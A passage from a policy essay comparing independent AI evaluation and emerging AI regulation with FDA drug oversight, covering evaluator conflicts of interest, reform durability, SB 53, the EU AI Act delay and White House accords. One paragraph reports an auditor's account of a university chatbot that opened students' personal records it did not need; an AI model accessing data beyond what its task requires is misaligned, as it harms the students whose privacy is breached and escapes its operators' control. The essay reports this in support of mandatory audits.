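| Who controls publication | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | The evaluator, after OpenAI's redactions and any delay | The institute, within its agreements with developers | The reviewer reports to the government | The FDA, which must protect trade secrets |
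| Do findings bind the company? | No | No | No | The government can act on them | The FDA can act on them |
| Can the company end access? | Apparently | Yes, and the pilots expire anyway | Yes, for unreleased models | Not without breaking the agreement | No |

The METR team works in the office every day, so it has more chance than a government inspector of noticing something that nobody planned to show it. FDA inspectors visit a factory occasionally and often announce the visit in advance, especially abroad.

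### Are the evaluators too close to the developers?

The harshest critic of METR's role, the blogger Gyges, compares its staff with financial auditors, who could not legally audit people they had lived with or dated (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

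Gyges also traces funding links between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation from which METR split off, and it also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges admits having no proof that the money given to RAND was meant for METR. These links are too indirect to show that Anthropic's investors influence METR's findings, but they make it hard to present METR as unconnected to the company.

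METR replies to such concerns mainly with rules about money. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts free use of their models. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could presumably pay for ordinary use of the models. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes its reports could withdraw that access. Gyges treats this as the least of the objections, but it seems a bigger threat to METR's independence than the free use does.

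Apollo Research, by contrast, argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should generally charge the market rate, as other professionals do. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its newest models, and that Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared pool or a government, but said that neither source exists yet. The Gujarat pollution trial supports paying evaluators from a shared pool.

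Several evaluators have agreed on a common standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its conditions at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in the standard. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or hope to. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time, and the team could still correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the job talks separately, so its own openness revealed what the checklist missed.

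Scientific journals have stricter rules. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines can discuss a recommendation affected by their conflict of interest, but can't vote on that recommendation.

None of these ties shows that an evaluator has biased a finding. But they matter more than they would for a fully published study, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on people who have seen it. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that sceptics in the industry already considered METR's ties to Anthropic unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

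### What do experiments show about audits and trust in AI?

The experimental evidence is thin, and it concerns labels on AI products, not inspectors inside developers.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about certification labels for AI systems. Labels increased trust and willingness to use the systems, especially where the stakes were high. In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers found that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a system performs. Worries about safety are probably closer to worries about performance.

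In a less encouraging study of 453 people, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that a seal of approval generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits Carpenter's argument about the FDA's reputation.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, and about three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring or independent review. People had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and the armed forces, while about a third had little or no confidence in governments or companies. However, people don't always behave as they predict in a survey, and those who trust a university to develop AI may not trust it as much to inspect another developer's AI.

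The public would not automatically believe a government inspector, and might be more inclined to believe one from a university. Most people have probably never heard of AI evaluators such as METR or Transluce, so they are likely to judge a report by what journalists, politicians and other researchers say about it. Persuading informed critics may therefore be the only practical way to persuade the public.

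### What would a more believable inspection cost?

The best evidence on how inspectors behave still comes from the Gujarat trial. Developers could copy much of its system by paying into a common fund that assigns the evaluators and has some of their work rechecked. The main difficulty would be finding enough evaluators, because so few people can do the job. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and teams of six at five developers would take 30 of them.

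Strict rules on past employment would make the shortage worse. If a fund excluded anyone who had worked for a developer in the previous 48 months, a ban applied in December 2026 would cover jobs held since the month after ChatGPT's launch and exclude most people who had helped to build recent models. Requiring evaluators to disclose those jobs would have almost no downside, and evaluators who had held them could leave the final judgement to colleagues without such ties.

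Rechecking an inspection makes a developer's methods harder to keep secret, because each additional reader could leak them or have them stolen. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. One government body could read the full METR report and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the report's conclusions, which would reveal less than publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute has the skills to do this, but it is also one of METR's funders, so a committee like the one that wrote to Anthropic might prefer to appoint its own expert.

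Inspectors with the power to stop a test or a release would slow development, and a mistaken alarm could hold up useful work. A weaker power would cause less delay. Evaluators could send a regulator a written warning at any time, without asking the developer, while the work continued. If anyone had held that power at OpenAI in June, there would at least be a dated record of the warning outside the company.

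Only a law or a contract can stop a developer from ending an inspection it dislikes. Anna August, a professional auditor of AI systems, argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) for compulsory audits that cover testing as well as released products. August describes a university whose chatbot had begun opening students' personal records without needing them. Its engineers fixed the fault and kept no official record of it. August learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire an auditor.

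## Why does some oversight outlast the scandal that created it?

A law can stop a developer from ending an inspection it dislikes, but a later legislature can repeal that law or cut the inspectors' budget. Oversight is politically durable if it keeps its powers, money and support after public attention fades. American drug approval has lasted since 1938, probably because companies, doctors and patients came to depend on it. Rules for AI developers are popular but much less secure, because few organised groups would lose much without them.

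### How a disaster becomes a law

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin discuss a common account of how regulation begins. In this account, a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public gets angry and politicians respond. A competing account, capture theory, holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

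Tragedy only partly explains the 1938 drug law, because the FDA had wanted a new law for years. Its officials toured with an exhibition called the Chamber of Horrors. According to Milbank Memorial Fund's *Deja Vu FDA*, it displayed letters from diabetics thanking the maker of a remedy called Banbar, next to the same patients' death certificates. The bill still stalled. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture wrote a report that included a bereaved mother's letter and photograph and presented the deaths as avoidable. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* says that Congress redrafted the bill based on this report and President Roosevelt signed it eight months after the first deaths.

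The elixir disaster got the law passed quickly, but its effect on what the law contained was probably more important. The FDA's earlier requests, according to FDA's *Part II*, included food standards, factory inspections and control of advertising. The duty to show that a drug was safe before selling it entered the bill only after the elixir deaths. The disaster could change the bill because officials were ready with an explanation and a matching remedy. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes officials exploiting such opportunities to expand their influence. That seems fair, but it doesn't mean the new powers were unnecessary.

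The tragedy account is also easy to overrate, because historians write more often about disasters that led to laws than about those that led only to hearings.

### Why many reforms decay

The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms after they became law in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), and Kamarck reviews his cases in *Reinventing Reform*. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks for a few people to lower rates for many, but by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undermined the reform. A 1996 law cut farm subsidies, but large subsidies were back by 2002. Airline deregulation lasted. It abolished controls on fares and routes, and airlines then rebuilt their businesses around competition, so going back would have been very difficult.

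In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cited research showing that federal programmes have about a 4 or 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially during their first decade. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths would do so within ten years. The risk is much lower for programmes that survive the first decade.

Patashnik said laws tend to last if they create groups with a stake in them, divide their opponents and lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. Laws are in more danger if they help many people a little and burden a few organised groups a lot, as most safety regulation does. A patient doesn't know that the FDA saved her from a heart attack she never had. Patashnik also thought a law's popularity when it passes is a poor guide to how long it will last.

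Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that opponents can defeat a law without repealing it, by denying it funding or passing later laws that make it irrelevant.

The evidence on how political parties affect whether a law lasts is mixed. One study that Patashnik cites found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law if only one party supported it. Patashnik and Zelizer cite another, which found that laws passed while one party controlled the government were more likely to keep their original form. Both findings could be true, since a party in full control may write a more coherent law that its opponents are also more eager to repeal.

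This research suggests four conditions for lasting oversight: a body with its own experts, a steady source of money, companies that have invested in complying, and organised groups that gain from enforcement. We could test them by looking for a system that had all four and collapsed, or one that had none and survived. But the conditions are easier to recognise in hindsight, so we should trust them less as predictions.

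### How drug approval survived its critics

By the 1970s, drug approval met most of these conditions. The FDA employed its own scientists, and drug companies had built departments to run trials. Approval also protected companies with good evidence against rivals that had none.

But critics such as Peltzman and Wardell argued that the FDA kept useful drugs from patients, and in the 1980s people with AIDS made the same complaint. Their complaint was a serious threat to the agency because drug approval is meant to protect patients. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters, led by the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 180 of them.

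The FDA yielded to pressure for faster approvals but kept its power to reject drugs. In 1987 it approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells. The company must then run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients.

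Some AIDS activists came to want stricter evidence that drugs worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new HIV drug, because doing so would leave patients with little idea how well it worked. Other activists disagreed, and the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in December 1995. The dispute shows that people harmed by slow approval may still have a lot to gain from requiring drugs to be approved.

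### Did user fees secure the FDA or make it dependent?

The other response to slow approval was to give the FDA more money. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency when they apply to sell a drug. The industry had resisted earlier proposals, partly because it feared that Congress would offset the fees by cutting the agency's own funding. The Act therefore required the fees to come on top of that funding, and the FDA promised to meet target times for its reviews. The agency hired about 600 people in the first five years.

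The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. By 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Industry fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on drugs and nearly half of its total budget.

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA gave them a reason to defend it. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on trials wants the agency to have enough reviewers to read the results promptly. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. If a renewal failed, the agency would have to lay off reviewers, which gives companies a strong position in those talks. The current fees expire in September 2027.

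There is some evidence that the deadlines affected safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. After the FDA disputed some of the data, the researchers revised their figures but stood by their conclusion. But the Government Accountability Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had barely changed, from 3.10% for 1985–1992 to 3.47% for 1993–2000. Withdrawals are rare, so this comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

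A clearer problem was that until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. The fees therefore helped speed up the approval of Vioxx but could not pay for tracking its harms. Companies had paid for the part of the agency's work that they wanted, though this doesn't mean they had bought its decisions. The rest depended on money from Congress.

Regular renewal can also strengthen oversight. The 2007 Act that gave the FDA new powers after the Vioxx scandal renewed the fees as well, so Congress had to pass it in some form. The 1997 renewal, however, relaxed the rules by allowing approval based on one trial plus confirming evidence. Permanent fees would reduce the industry's bargaining power, but Congress would lose a regular occasion to give the FDA new powers.

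### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Fees did not prevent the government from cutting the FDA's staff. In April 2025 the health department began laying off about 3,500 of the agency's employees, close to a fifth of the total. It said that drug reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs, but many of their support staff lost theirs. The agency still approved 46 new drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024, but that count does not measure how carefully it reviewed the drugs or whether it could still detect harm afterwards.

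During the government shutdown that autumn, the FDA used fees it had already collected to continue its reviews, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. The law also lets the FDA collect fees only if its government funding stays above a set level. This rule was meant to stop Congress from replacing public money with industry money, but if Congress cut public funding deeply enough, the agency could lose the fees too.

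Officials can change standards without a new law. In 2026, Prasad and Makary made one trial the default for drug approval, using flexibility that Congress had granted in 1997. Drugs still need approval, but there may now be less evidence behind an approved drug than many patients assume.

Public trust in the FDA had fallen before the layoffs of 2025. Surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, found that 65% of Americans trusted the agency at least a fair amount to make the right health recommendations in June 2023, and 53% in January 2025. If Carpenter is right that the FDA's power depends on its reputation, this loss of trust makes it easier for politicians to cut the agency, because fewer people will object.

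### California's second attempt

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024. The same month he asked three academics for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more published information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm.

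SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted some of this by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but SB 53 does not.

Unlike the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, SB 53 did not follow a disaster. Its drafters had to find wording that a sceptical governor and powerful companies would accept, and they defined incidents so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the law. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that early choices about rules can shape policy for a long time, and New York and Illinois have now copied SB 53's definition.

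SB 53 mostly requires leading developers to write down and follow practices they already had. This made it easier to pass but may also make it easier to repeal. A drug maker that has already paid for large trials would not want its rivals excused from them, but an AI developer that has spent little on compliance would not lose much if the law were repealed.

### Europe postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

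The delay had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. But it came when the law was especially vulnerable. Companies that prepared on time had spent money that slower rivals had not, and everyone now has less reason to believe the next deadline.

The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people. Those apps have identifiable victims, and few companies would defend them in public. The postponed duties, by contrast, protect people who may never know that an AI system rejected them. This difference fits Patashnik's account of which laws last, although a single amendment is weak evidence.

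### Orders and promises from the White House

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models before release. About ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

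That was far more power than any AI law had given an American regulator, but it met almost none of the conditions for lasting oversight. In August five Democratic senators complained about the government's "opaque standards" for judging models (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Companies can't invest in meeting a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't judge whether officials applied it fairly. A later president could abandon the practice without asking Congress, or use it against a company he dislikes.

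On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with Trump. The companies promised strong internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". The agreement says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Critics in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) doubted that self-policing would work, and according to the article, the companies already did some of what they promised.

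Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the agreement had no means of enforcement and described it as a stopgap while Congress remained stuck. Duball also cited a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Rival companies could not have policed OpenAI's handling of those concerns, because they had no access to its internal messages.

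The agreement now has at least some dates. On 3 December the companies told the White House that they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. And each company hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false results in Gujarat.

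### Attempts to override the states

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so the state laws are the main binding rules for American developers. Technology companies and the White House have repeatedly tried to override them. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported. Later that year Congress left a similar provision out of its defence bill, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*.

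Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed a statement suggesting that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

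But pressure that has no legal force can still weaken a law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to EPIC, the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. A state may reasonably prefer a weaker law to years in court.

Congress may still override the states with support from both parties. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and applied similar rules nationally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, calling this a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn a floor into a ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter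 rules than the federal ones. Under a ceiling, New York could not keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if federal law gave developers 15 days.

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after the midterm elections, Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a federal limit on state rules less likely. It doesn't make a strong federal law likely, because Trump can veto one and both parties are divided over AI, as Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described.

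Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked on an AI safety bill with the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* says the senators were responding mainly to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and his warning that AI could cause human extinction. If so, one insider's prediction influenced them more than the Hugging Face attack did.

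### How AI oversight compares with drug approval

| Condition | Drug approval | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | White House agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experts | FDA scientists, though fewer since 2025 | Little; reports go to an emergency services office | The AI Office | A task force of senior officials |
| Steady money | Industry fees and public funds | The state budget | Public funds | No dedicated source announced |
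| Companies' investment in complying | Very large | Small, mostly existing practice | Some, undermined by delay | Small so far |
| Groups that gain from enforcement | Patients, doctors, makers of proven drugs | Safety campaigners, perhaps careful developers | Consumer and rights groups | Few beyond auditors |

Judged by these conditions, the White House agreement looks the most fragile. It may still last for a while because it requires little of its signatories, but in that case it would also achieve little.

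An industry fee could give AI oversight steady funding. The FDA's experience suggests that the fee should cover monitoring and inspections as well as reviews before release, and that companies should have no part in setting the inspectors' deadlines. Insurers could become the organised group that AI oversight lacks. If they charged higher premiums to developers with poor safety records, careful developers would have a financial reason to want honest audits of everyone.

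### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Leading developers have asked for regulation, and critics suspect their motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture". According to Olson, he and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought Anthropic's chief executive was sincere in proposing new rules but also thought they "would be good for his business over the long-term".

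Oversight can cost small developers a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. A $10 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 10% from one that earns $100 million. Drug regulation seems to have favored large companies at first, since they produced a growing share of new drugs after 1962. Small biotechnology firms later invented many of the most important drugs, but they often sold them to large companies that could afford the trials.

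Regulators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers of the most capable models with revenue above $500 million, and the June draft in Congress used the same figure, so both burden the leaders more than their challengers. With that threshold, the small developer in the example would pay nothing, and a company just above it would pay 2% of its revenue.

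This reply doesn't work for every rule. A pause in developing the most advanced models would stop challengers from catching up, and a ban on openly released models would remove the cheapest competition. Someone can consistently support incident reporting and oppose both of these measures.

A company's selfish motive for supporting a rule also doesn't prove that the rule is bad. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, concluded that the 1906 food and drug law had several causes. Some producers wanted to handicap their rivals, while reformers wanted buyers to know what they were getting. It is more useful to judge a rule by how it affects a well-run competitor and a careless incumbent. For example, an audit does little to protect a market leader that could fail it through carelessness.

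### Does distrust strengthen oversight or stall it?

In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 81% put safety before innovation, Claims Journal reported. Nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping development to understand the risks better. But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the poll did not show which goal they would choose if they had to.

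Democrats and Republicans largely agree that there should be rules for AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The parties differ more on whether they trust the government to regulate well. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. This gap may largely reflect which party held the presidency, in which case it could reverse after the next election.

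Opinion of OpenAI has also become partisan, but Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic's reputation within one point of each other in 2026, according to Axios. Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration that year over military uses of its models may have improved its standing with Democrats.

Distrust of companies can increase the demand for rules. *Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer, compared countries and found more regulation where people trusted each other less. People in low-trust countries wanted more government control even where they knew the government was corrupt. The comparison can't establish that distrust causes regulation, but it suggests that people will accept a flawed regulator if they think the alternative is worse.

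Distrust can also block particular rules. Olson reported that four leading developers endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, and that critics immediately attacked it because they didn't trust the companies proposing it. Developers can lobby against a rule they oppose, but their support can also hurt a rule because people suspect a trick. Distrust of the evaluators makes this worse, because lawmakers have nobody obvious to give the work to.

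In 1938 Congress could respond to public anger by strengthening the FDA, which already employed chemists and had just tracked down the elixir, instead of trusting the drug makers. American politicians who want to act on the present distrust of AI developers would first have to create such an agency or greatly expand one, and trust in government agencies is divided by party. If Democrats passed a strict law alone, Republicans would have a reason to repeal it when they returned to power. A weaker law with support from both parties might last longer, but only if it gave inspectors enough power to find problems worth reporting.
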